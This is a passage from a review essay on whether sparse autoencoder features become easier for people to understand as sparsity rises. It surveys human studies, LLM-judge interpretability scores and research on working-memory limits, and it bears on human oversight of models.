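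The researchers looked through the trials by hand and judged that matching the categories had only partly solved the problem of elimination. Some of the same team later measured how well people can do by elimination alone. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the original task for neurons but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the neuron's range, which carry almost no information about it. People should have fallen to 50%, the rate for guessing, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a newer model, ViT-B/32.

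This makes scores for different models hard to compare. In an earlier study by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ViT-B/32 scored about 26 points above its new baseline, while ResNet-50 scored about 23 points above its own. Comparing neurons with learned directions within one model is probably safer, but their baselines could also differ.

### Pointing and naming

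Colin and colleagues switched to tasks with no wrong image to reject, so people could not answer by elimination. They tested six vision transformers, which split an image into patches much as a language model splits text into tokens. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of images, with or without captions, and can be used for many purposes.

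For each model, the researchers trained an SAE on the last layer and selected the features that mattered most to the model's classification of 559 varied images. People saw nine images that activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and an image generated to activate it as strongly as possible. In the pointing task, they clicked the spot on a new image where they expected the feature to be active. A click scored 50 where the heatmap was at its average value and 100 where it was at its highest. In the naming task, people described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

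The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short conference version by Colin, Oliver and Serre, reports that 228 of those people did the pointing task. The agreement column below measures how similarly different people described the same feature.

| Model | Type | Pointing | Agreement on names | Confidence |
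|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although the model came last on both pointing and agreement. Ranking the six models by how well people said they understood the features would have given a very different order, which is direct evidence that self-reports can't replace tests of understanding.

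Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the models that could predict these scores. Locality, which is how much a feature's heatmap is concentrated in a small part of the image, predicted them, but how well a model classified images did not. Locality's rank correlation was 0.91 with pointing, 0.82 with agreement on names, and 0.99 with a separate score for how well the names fitted the images. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the models in exactly the same order.) This makes sense, because a heatmap that covers one wheel leaves the viewer fewer possibilities to consider than one that covers half the street.

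The other predictor was coarse-grained alignment, or how closely a model's judgements of similarity between broad categories match people's. For example, people might be asked whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The correlations with the three human scores were about 0.85 on one set of such judgements, and positive but not statistically significant on another. Alignment on finer distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, did not predict any of the scores.

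These correlations are suggestive at best, since they rest on six models. The paper reports around thirty correlations, so one or two would probably pass the usual test of significance by chance. Locality and alignment may also vary together, in which case six models are too few to separate their effects. The result for locality is more convincing than the rest because it holds for agreement on names, a score that doesn't use the heatmaps.

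Locality is a form of sparsity, and the researchers measured it with the same formula they had used for directions and neurons. But locality describes how much of an image one feature covers, while L0 is the number of features active on one patch. An SAE could have very few active features per patch, each covering the whole image.

The comparison did not test the effect of L0, the number of active features, because every SAE kept exactly 38 active per patch. Five of the six SAEs also had the same dictionary size, 7,680, yet their pointing scores ranged from 71 to 86. Anyone judging those five by L0 and dictionary size alone would have rated them equally readable. L0 may still have contributed indirectly. If some models represent more concepts per patch than others, 38 features would be too few for some and about right for others, and part of the gap might disappear at a different L0.

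A person who names a feature correctly may also not know when it will be active. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked 16 people to describe two features from an SAE for images and then predict how active each would be in new images. Most people correctly identified the features as "branches" and "water", but the predictions had an average correlation of only 0.51 with the true activity for branches and 0.63 for water. The feature wasn't active at all in six of the images, and only seven people recognised all or nearly all of these cases. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions. Two features are too few to generalize from, but the result suggests that an overseer who reads a short label such as "water" on a diagram may expect the feature to be active in many places where it isn't.

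### Whether language models agree with people

Human tests are expensive. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of Zimmermann's experiments at $12,000. Researchers therefore often use a model to rate how clear features are, which is only useful if its ratings match people's.

On the intruder task, a language model's scores mostly agree with people's. Paulo and Belrose gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same 105 features as people, and the rank correlation between its scores and the human ones was 0.83. On a smaller set of 40 features, the correlation between the two human raters was 0.87, so Claude agreed with a person almost as well as another person did. People usually scored higher than the model, which makes it unlikely that the model was relying on patterns too obscure for people to notice.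 The Pearson correlation between human and language-model scores on the 105 features was lower, at 0.75, and the scores of a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a correlation of only 0.52 with the human ones.

How closely a language model's scores match people's also depends on the model's task. Paulo and Belrose also gave a language model written descriptions of features. Its scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the human intruder scores when it decided whether a highlighted token activated the feature, but only 0.48 when it decided whether a passage contained any activating token. So a feature that does well on this kind of automated test may still be hard for people to recognise.

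The evidence is weaker for images. Klindt and colleagues replaced people in the two-image task with a program that picks the new image most similar to the activating ones. It matched people's choices moderately well in the early layers of ResNet50, where features tend to be simple, but not in later layers. Chiaburu and colleagues compared a language model's scores with human ones on 14 images and found a correlation of 0.62. With so few images, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

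All these correlations were measured across features or images, and none across L0s. An automated judge could rank the features of one SAE as people do, yet its scores could still change differently from theirs as L0 changes. For example, a lower L0 might produce narrower features, such as one for an obscure programming library or a rare word, that a language model could describe easily but most people could not. Ruling this out would require human and automated scores at several L0s.

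### The nearest thing to a human test of L0

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to running such a test in *C2R*. They proposed a change to SAE training meant to reduce splitting and absorption, and used OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini to score the resulting features. To check its scores, they gave three annotators 30 features from a layer of Gemma-2-2b. The features came from SAEs trained with and without the change, at five settings of L0.

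For each feature, an annotator read texts that activated it, summarised what they had in common in one sentence, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. Each annotator made 450 predictions. On average, 97.3% of them matched GPT-5-mini's, so each annotator disagreed with the model about 12 times. The correlation between the annotators' scores for the features and the model's was lower, at 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86. High agreement on single predictions is to be expected, because the task is easy for most features. For example, it is easy to predict that a feature that responds to words for round things will not be active on a sentence about mortgage lobbyists.

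Jin and colleagues report how well the annotators agreed with GPT-5-mini, but not how accurate the annotators were, overall or at each L0. The study therefore supports using GPT-5-mini as a judge on this task, but it doesn't show whether people found the features clearer at one L0 than at another.

Separate scores would probably not have settled the question anyway. If the 30 features were divided evenly, there were only six at each L0, three from each type of SAE. The range of L0s was probably also narrow. The main experiments used 60, 80, 100 and 120, all below the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for the same model.

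The intruder scores that Paulo and Belrose report suggest that features vary widely in clarity, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. A study comparing two L0s would therefore need roughly 140 features at each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and more than 500 at each to detect a 5-point difference. Paulo and Belrose tested 105 features with two judges, so the smaller study is feasible.

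But even a large study could be misleading if it used the intruder task unchanged. Consider the feature that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". Four passages would have words starting with S highlighted, and the fifth would have random words highlighted. The judge would nearly always pick the fifth, without learning about the exception. The feature for "short" would do even better, because the same word would be highlighted in all four passages. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption and splitting in SAEs with a lower L0, so scores could rise as L0 fell even while the general features became less reliable. The task would catch this only if some intruders contained the concept but left the feature inactive, such as a passage with "short" highlighted. A judge who had worked out "starts with S" would then fail to find the intruder, and the feature's score would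 fall.

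## What automated scores say about sparsity

The human studies haven't settled whether features become clearer as L0 falls. But language models have scored features from hundreds of SAEs, with L0s from about 20 to 1,000, and the scores usually rise as L0 falls. Most of the evidence that sparser features are easier to understand comes from these scores, so the strength of that evidence depends on what they measure.

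### How a language model scores a feature

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to single neurons, but researchers now use it mostly for SAE features. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and collect passages that activate the feature.
2. Mark the active tokens and have a language model, the explainer, write a short description of what they have in common.
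3. Give a language-model judge the description and some new passages, and have it predict the feature's activity.
4. Compare the predictions with the feature's real activity.

There are three common versions of the last two steps, which *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) defines as follows.

| Score | What the judge predicts | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the feature is active on each token, from 1 to 10 | Correlation with the real strengths |
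| Detection | Whether a passage activates the feature at all | How well the judge separates active passages from inactive ones |
| Fuzzing | Which tokens in a passage activate the feature | How well the judge separates active tokens from inactive ones |

Bills and colleagues used simulation. Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), by Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues. Most of the recent work uses one of these two methods.

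*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) has eight tests for comparing SAEs, including a form of detection that many later papers use. The judge gets 14 passages, four that activate the feature and ten random ones. The score is the share of correct answers.

In the earlier example, a feature is active only on North American countries but gets the description "words for countries". The four activating passages mention Canada or Mexico, and two of the random ones mention France and Japan. The judge predicts activity in all six. It is wrong about the two that mention France and Japan and right about the other 12, so the score is 12/14, or 86%. A description that specified North America would score 100%. But if none of the random passages mentioned a country, the vaguer description would score 100% too.

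If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers "inactive" gets ten of the 14 right, or 71%, which makes the scores look better than they are. Chanin ran the test on a public Gemma SAE and got an average of 0.839, fewer than two passages better than always answering "inactive". Other papers use equal numbers of active and inactive passages, where the same strategy would score 50%, so their scores are not comparable with those from SAEBench. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variance in automated scores.

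These scores are still worth using. Karvonen and colleagues can score 1,000 features in about nine minutes, whereas a human study of 280 features would be a large project. The scores are also repeatable. Chanin ran the test five times on the same SAE and got a standard deviation of 0.004. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues found moderate rank correlations with human scores, at 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The scores can also detect large differences, since SAE features score far above individual neurons.

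Among the four similar SAE variants that Chanin compared, the scores varied more between training runs and checkpoints than between variants. If a paper reports a slightly higher score after a small change in L0, the difference could easily be due to chance variation in training.

### Scores at different L0s

SAEBench has the broadest comparison. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on the same data in the same order, with three dictionary sizes and target L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They report that a lower L0 "often helps" the automated score and that a larger dictionary generally raises it.

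Both changes also tended to increase absorption, as in the earlier first-letter tests, so they raised the score while making general features less complete. Karvonen and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved reconstruction and scores on two tests of whether researchers can change one concept without disturbing others. Scores on those two tests were best at L0s above 400. One of them, targeted probe perturbation, is hard to trust, because Chanin found that its scores get worse as an SAE trains. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between all their tests, which is not the same as the range people understand best.

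Reconstruction quality and the difficulty of the detection test also change with L0 in this comparison. The average feature is active on a fraction L0/D of tokens, where D is the dictionary size. With 65,536 features, that is 0.03% of tokens at an L0 of 20 and about 1% at 640. If activity were spread evenly over the text, a random passage of 128 tokens would have about a 4% chance of activating the average feature at the lower L0 and about a 70% chance at the higher one. These numbers are rough, because real features are active in clusters and vary greatly in frequency. But at a low L0, the judge can usually be right by answering "inactive" for a random passage. At a high L0, it may also have to recognise weak activations, which are harder to predict. Some of the rise in the score could therefore come from an easier test instead of clearer features.

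In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) used the same detection test on Gemma SAEs with 65,536 features. They trained both top-k and BatchTopK SAEs at k = 32 and k = 128. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. For both types, the SAE with more active features tended to score lower.

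They then trained a single "hierarchical" SAE to minimise

(1/128) × (‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ₁₂₈‖²)

where h is the model's activation and ĥⱼ is the reconstruction from the j strongest features. An ordinary top-k SAE with k = 128 minimises only the last of these terms, so its weaker features need to be useful only as part of the full set. The hierarchical SAE also has to do well with one feature, with two, and so on, which pushes each feature to add something to the stronger ones. Its score was almost the same with 128 active features as with 32.

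This suggests that features don't have to become harder to describe as more of them are active, and that the training objective matters too. But the ordinary SAEs with k = 32 and k = 128 were separate networks with different features, whereas the hierarchical SAE had one set of features and only the number kept on each token changed. Going from 32 to 128 adds mostly weak activations, and the test draws its activating passages mainly from strong ones, so the score should change little. Scoring an ordinary SAE trained with k = 128 at both settings would have shown how much of the stability comes from this effect.

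The hierarchical SAE, with 128 active features, scored about as well as SAEs trained for 32. Balagansky and colleagues found that its features were active less often but more strongly, and they suggest that the stronger activity may be why it scored well. They also say that user studies are still needed.

The largest difference comes from a language model that was sparse from the start. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories. In the sparse model, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block can be active at once. A language model described 100 neurons from each model, then classified 20 new passages per neuron, half of which activated that neuron.

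| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, equal prediction error | 1,024 | None | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | None | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model and the dense model of equal width have the same design apart from the limit, which makes the sparse model somewhat worse at predicting text. The other dense model matches the sparse model's prediction error but has an eighth as many neurons. The sparse model scored much higher than both, so neither width nor accuracy can explain the gap.

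This is good evidence that a strict limit produces neurons that are easier to describe, at least in a small model of simple stories. But it only compares a limit of 8 with no limit. It leaves out the models the researchers trained with limits of 16, 32 and 64, so it doesn't show whether 8 is better than 64. The sparse model's neurons are also part of the model itself, whereas an SAE with a low L0 mixes concepts because it has to approximate a model that could use any number of them at once.

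### A score that includes a sparsity penalty

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, wanted a score that didn't need a language model as a judge. They used GPT-4.1 to write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects. The two stories in a pair describe opposites, such as an extremely powerful computer and a device that cannot add two numbers. The contrast score is the largest difference in any one feature's average activity between the two stories. The independence score is the furthest that any feature's activity on the pair departs from its average over all pairs. The final score is

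contrast + independence − 0.25 × sparsity

"Sparsity" here is the number of active features, so a higher value means a less sparse SAE. If two SAEs have the same contrast and independence scores, the one with fewer active features always gets the higher interpretability score.

Gulko and colleagues added the penalty because early results showed that interpretability fell as more features were active. They set its weight to 0.25 because that value gave the best match with SAEBench scores on 48 SAEs, raising the rank correlation from 0.55 to 0.71. They report that SAEs with fewer active features are more interpretable, but the penalty produces part of that result.

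The penalty may be a sensible way to predict SAEBench scores with little compute. It improved the match, which suggests that SAEBench scores do fall as L0 rises. But anyone who cites CE-Bench as separate evidence for sparsity is counting the SAEBench result twice. The correlation of 0.71 is probably also too high, because Gulko and colleagues appear to have measured it on the same SAEs they used to choose the weight.

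### What a high score can miss

A feature that is active on a single word is easy to describe, and a judge can predict it almost perfectly, but it may reveal little about the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies with randomized weights. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the random copies got fuzzing scores similar to those from the trained model. As a control, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

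Random weights still pass along information about which word came in, so an SAE can find features for individual words even in an untrained model. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. The entropy is 0 bits if a feature is active on only one token, and 3 bits if its activity is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, where one would expect more abstract features, but tended to stay low in the copies with random weights.

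The judge's predictions about these features were correct, and a person could probably have made them too. But a high score is not evidence that the features explain something the model learned. Other results are more favourable to the scores. The gap between trained and random models was wider for small Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues note that Anthropic's earlier work on a one-layer model found a clear difference. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Pythia model with one billion parameters, using detection instead of fuzzing, and the trained model scored slightly higher.

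Heap and colleagues used a k of 32 for nearly all their SAEs, so they don't show whether lowering L0 produces more single-word features. If it does, it would raise automated scores for a reason that has little to do with understanding the model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact but forced each SAE feature's direction to stay close to a random starting point during training. At an L0 of 160, these SAEs scored 0.88 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The test used 200 features from each SAE and 100 passages per feature, half of which activated it.

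This result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting point, so a feature could still have a similarity of 0.6 with some learned direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the features could still reflect a great deal of learning. More importantly, the score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder in these SAEs was free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

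The experiment mainly shows that a good score is not evidence that a feature's direction is right. This matters because anyone who uses features to explain how a model reaches its output relies on the direction.

A score can avoid some of these problems if it tests features against something other than their own descriptions. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched the features of image SAEs to human-labelled attributes. They also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and checked whether the features matched to "striped" switched on. Of all the measures they tried, only their matching score and this test reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended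 to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. But someone has to label the concepts first, so the method can't evaluate features for concepts nobody thought to label.

### Features that miss cases

A description can also fit all of a feature's examples while the feature is inactive on many similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated it and had the model write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The method doesn't use descriptions, so a bad description can't cause a low result.

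Sensitivity was measured on a Gemma SAE with about a million features and an L0 of 107. Of the 1,347 features with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of 0.2 or less. So about 6% of these high-scoring features failed to activate on at least half of the new texts.

Most of the misses were due to the features, not to poor imitations in the generated texts. People compared some of these texts with a feature's real examples without knowing which kind of text they were judging. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

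Tian and colleagues also compared SAEs with different L0s and dictionary sizes. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Within each size, it was slightly lower at lower L0s, varying by only about 0.02 across L0s from 20 to 200. Automated scores show the opposite pattern, with higher scores at lower L0s and larger dictionary sizes. Someone who chose an SAE by its automated score alone would therefore tend to pick one whose features miss more cases.

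These averages probably make large SAEs look better than they are. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that needed a long context to activate. This removed about half the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% of those in the million-feature SAEs.

### Features that are active much of the time

Some features are active on a large share of all tokens, and a low L0 limits how many of these there can be. L0 is the sum, over all features, of the fraction of tokens on which each one is active. A feature active on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 500 features that are each active on one token in a thousand.

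Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that many frequently active features have recognisable roles, such as tracking a token's position or part of speech. A model may need this information nearly all the time. Researchers have often treated frequently active features as faults in the SAE, and Karvonen and colleagues list uninterpretable ones among the problems that the usual measures can miss.

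Detection is badly suited to features that are active on many tokens. If a feature is active on 10% of tokens, spread evenly, nearly every 128-token passage will activate it, so the judge has almost no inactive passages for comparison. A low detection score for such a feature may therefore reflect passage length rather than how hard the feature is to understand. Fuzzing should work better because it tests individual tokens. If an SAE loses these features as L0 falls, its average score could rise even though it no longer captures something the model uses often.

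### Whether the scores predict what a feature does

Automated scores don't measure how a feature affects the model's output. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes and checking whether the concept in the feature's description appears in the text.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five types of SAE and six L0s. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the steering score combined the three ratings. When the researchers compared the SAEs in pairs, the one with the better automated interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the two scores were unrelated.

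The relationship was much stronger at low L0s. Each row below compares 15 SAEs. Kendall's τ is the share of SAE pairs ranked in the same order by both scores minus the share ranked in opposite orders.

| L0 | Kendall's τ | Pairs in which the scores agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

This is some evidence in favour of sparse SAEs, because at an L0 of 50 better automated scores were associated with features that were more useful for steering. But only the result at 50 is statistically significant, and each row combines results from three language models, so differences between the models could explain some of the pattern. The table also doesn't show that steering works better at a low L0.

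Steering was weak in any case, with an average score between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, depending on the language model. Wang and colleagues roughly doubled that score by choosing the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. SAEs with higher automated scores did not gain more from this selection (τ = −0.07). An overseer who wants to change a model's behaviour would therefore do better to test what each feature does than to choose the features with the clearest descriptions.

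## How many features people can reason about at once

Even if every feature has one clear meaning, an overseer still has to work out what several of them do together. The best-known estimates of how many items people can hold in mind are seven and four, but neither directly gives a maximum length for an explanation. The experiments behind them measured different abilities, and most hid the material before people answered, whereas an overseer can keep looking at the explanation.

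### Limits on memory

The number seven comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which reviewed two main kinds of experiments. In one, people identified a single sound, taste or sight, such as which of several tones they had just heard. They rarely confused four tones but often made mistakes with five or more. In the other, people listened to a list and repeated it back. They could recall about nine binary digits, seven decimal digits or five short words.

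Miller suspected that the similar numbers were a coincidence, because the limit on identifying one thing is measured in bits and the limit on recall is measured in chunks. Each of the short words came from a list of 1,000, so it carried about ten bits, compared with one for a binary digit. Yet people could recall more than half as many words as binary digits.

A feature that takes many bits to identify may take up only one chunk in the memory of a reader who knows it well, so description length is probably a poor guide to memory load. The limit on identifying single things applies when a display shows how strongly a feature is active. People can tell apart only about five levels of brightness, or 2.3 bits, so a highlight whose brightness shows a feature's strength gives the reader much less than the 7 bits that Ayonrinde and colleagues allow for that strength.

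Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the underlying limit on recall is about four chunks, usually between three and five. People can recall more items by grouping them into chunks. Someone who sees FBICBSIBMIRS may recall all twelve letters as four familiar acronyms.

This limit of four shows up only under narrow conditions. Cowan left out experiments in which the items stayed in view, because people can recall a few, then look again and recall more. The review also left out tasks in which people had to process the items while remembering them, since the processing may take up some of the same capacity. An overseer reading a diagram can look back at it, which lets them use more than four features, but they also have to reason about the features, which leaves less room to remember them. The number they can reason about at once could therefore be higher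 or lower than four.

Psychologists also still disagree about the number. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared two tasks that usually give different answers. In one, which usually gives estimates of three or four, people saw coloured squares and later judged whether one of them had changed colour. The estimates were higher when people saw the squares for five seconds instead of about a tenth of a second, probably because they had time to group them. In the other task, people learned a key press for each of nine visual properties, then responded to figures that combined several. This gave an estimate one higher than the brief version of the squares task.

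Morra and colleagues suggest that both tasks draw on the same capacity, but that people use one unit of it in the squares task for the operation they have to carry out. If they are right, working with the features also uses up some of an overseer's capacity, so the number of features an overseer can handle depends on the question they are trying to answer. Other researchers reject a fixed number and argue that people spread their attention over everything they see, with less precision for each item.

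### Limits on relating things to each other

*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) came closer to the overseer's problem, because it measured how many variables people can relate to each other rather than how many they can store. The study used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. If the difference between carrot and chocolate also depends on whether the cakes have icing, the interaction is three-way.

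The participants were 30 academics who were used to reading this kind of data. They saw bar graphs of interactions between fictitious variables and completed sentences describing the pattern. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. Participants said things like "I kept losing information" after the harder problems, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), an article on the news site Phys.org.

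Halford also warned in *How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) that a worker who faces too many variables may switch to a simplified version of the task that doesn't take everything into account. An overseer who simplified an explanation in this way would still reach a decision, perhaps without anyone noticing that it ignored some of the features.

*Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (Du and Sun, 2022) later used a version of this task with 86 students who knew little about interactions. Each student answered two problems of each type below. Every problem had four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

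| Problem | Bars shown | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate two-way interactions | 8 | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two separate three-way interactions | 16 | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 16 | 72% | 65 seconds |

Accuracy fell by 8 to 12 points when people had to relate one more variable while the number of bars stayed the same. When the number of bars doubled but the interactions stayed three-way, people took longer but were no less accurate. The 16-bar problems came later in the session, so practice may have hidden some of the difficulty added by the extra bars. Even so, these results suggest that accuracy depends less on how many things are on the screen than on how many of them the reader has to consider together.

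The graphs stayed on the screen until the students answered, so their mistakes can't have come from forgetting them. Keeping an explanation visible reduces the load on memory, but people can still struggle to relate its parts. However, Halford and colleagues chose problems that people could not easily break into steps, while an overseer can often take an explanation one step at a time and write down the intermediate results. The study is a reason to worry about an explanation in which the effects of four or five features all depend on each other, but it doesn't show that an explanation with ten features is too long.

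People can also miss simple relationships in a very small display. Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, showed people bar graphs for 15 seconds and told them to remember at least two interesting patterns. One graph had four bars, for the heights of two children at ages 10 and 12, and one of the children had shrunk. 44% of people missed this when other bars separated that child's two bars, but nobody missed it when the two bars were side by side. In three other scenarios, with four or six bars, 46% to 58% of people missed an equally implausible pattern in one layout, and 13% to 32% missed it in the other.

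Four bars can be paired in six ways, and people evidently compared only some of the pairs. An overseer with a specific question and more time would probably do better. But the experiment shows that cutting a display to four items doesn't guarantee that people will see how the items relate, and that rearranging items can help a great deal even when none are removed.

Memory for relationships seems to be fragile too. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) tested people on lists of words. People made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly confused the correct word with another from the same list and very rarely with one that wasn't on it. An overseer might remember that a diagram contained features for "Digital" and "Group" but mix up what each did. This mistake would be hard to notice, because each piece the overseer remembered was in the diagram.

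### Six features with six effects or 64 cases

The psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory to explain why some material is hard to learn. In this theory, element interactivity is the extent to which a learner has to consider several things together. There are many chemical symbols to learn, but their element interactivity is low because a student can learn that Fe is iron without knowing that Cu is copper. Balancing a chemical equation has high element interactivity, because changing one number can unbalance the rest of the equation.

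Two explanations with equally many features can differ in the same way. Suppose six features affect how likely a model is to refuse a request, and each is either on or off. If each feature raises or lowers a refusal score by a fixed amount, the reader has six effects to learn. But a feature for weapons might raise the score only when a feature for fiction is off. If every combination of features can have its own result, the reader has 2⁶ = 64 cases to learn and can't work out any of them from the others.

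Most explanations probably fall between these extremes. The table shows how many effects the reader has to learn in addition to the score with all six features off.

| How the six features interact | Effects to learn |
|---|---|
| None of them interact | 6 |
| They form three separate pairs | 9 |
| They form two separate groups of three | 14 |
| Any two can interact, but larger groups add nothing new | 21 |
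| Any combination can have its own effect | 63 |

L0 could be the same in every row, so a designer can't use it to determine which of these situations the reader is in. An overseer needs only one of the cases to know what happened on one prompt, but needs the others to predict what the model would do if some of the features were off.

A lower L0 helps somewhat. If no more than two of the six features can be active at once, a reader has only 22 cases to learn instead of 64, even if the features interact arbitrarily. But this benefit disappears in a dictionary of realistic size, because 25,000 features form more than 312 million possible pairs, too many for anyone to learn. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this kind of count to argue for independent additivity, the requirement that people can understand features one at a time. A reader can then learn each feature's effect once and apply that knowledge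 wherever the feature appears.

Standard SAEs meet the requirement of independent additivity in one sense, because the decoder adds up the directions of the active features. But this applies only to the reconstruction of the activation, and the model's later layers can still respond to a combination of features in a way that nobody could predict from each feature separately. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the 6 doesn't favour any particular last digit by itself and leads to a 5 only in combination with the 9. So people reading an SAE's features can still have to work out how they interact.

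Ayonrinde and colleagues also accept some features that people can understand only as a group, such as the trees of related features that their hierarchical code requires. The reader then has to understand each tree as a whole but can ignore how the trees relate to each other, much as with the separate pairs and groups of three in the table.

The reader may also be able to replace many cases with one short rule. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (Feldman, 2000) tested how easily people learn categories defined by a few on/off properties. Categories were harder to learn when their shortest logical formula was longer, even when the number of properties was the same. For example, "A and B" has a length of two, counting each mention of a property, while "exactly one of A and B" has a length of four because its formula is "A and not B, or B and not A".

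The rule "refuse if all six features are on" can be written with six mentions of features, while "refuse if an odd number of the six are on" takes about 40 in the usual notation. Both rules cover the same 64 cases, but the first is much easier to apply. Feldman's categories had only three or four properties, so it is uncertain how well his result carries over to six. Ronaldo Vigo also showed in 2006 that some of the formulas Feldman used were not the shortest possible. The length of a formula also depends on which terms are allowed. If "odd" counts as a single term, the second rule becomes very short, and anyone who already understands the term will find it easy to state.

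### What experts can group together

Experts can treat several items as one because they have learned which items belong together. The best-known evidence comes from *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973). A master, a strong amateur and a beginner looked at a chess position for five seconds and tried to reconstruct it from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game and had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed randomly, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage.

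Chase and Simon concluded that the chess master had the same limited short-term memory as everyone else but used it to store familiar patterns of several pieces. They suggested that short-term memory holds only a label for each pattern, which the player uses to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory.

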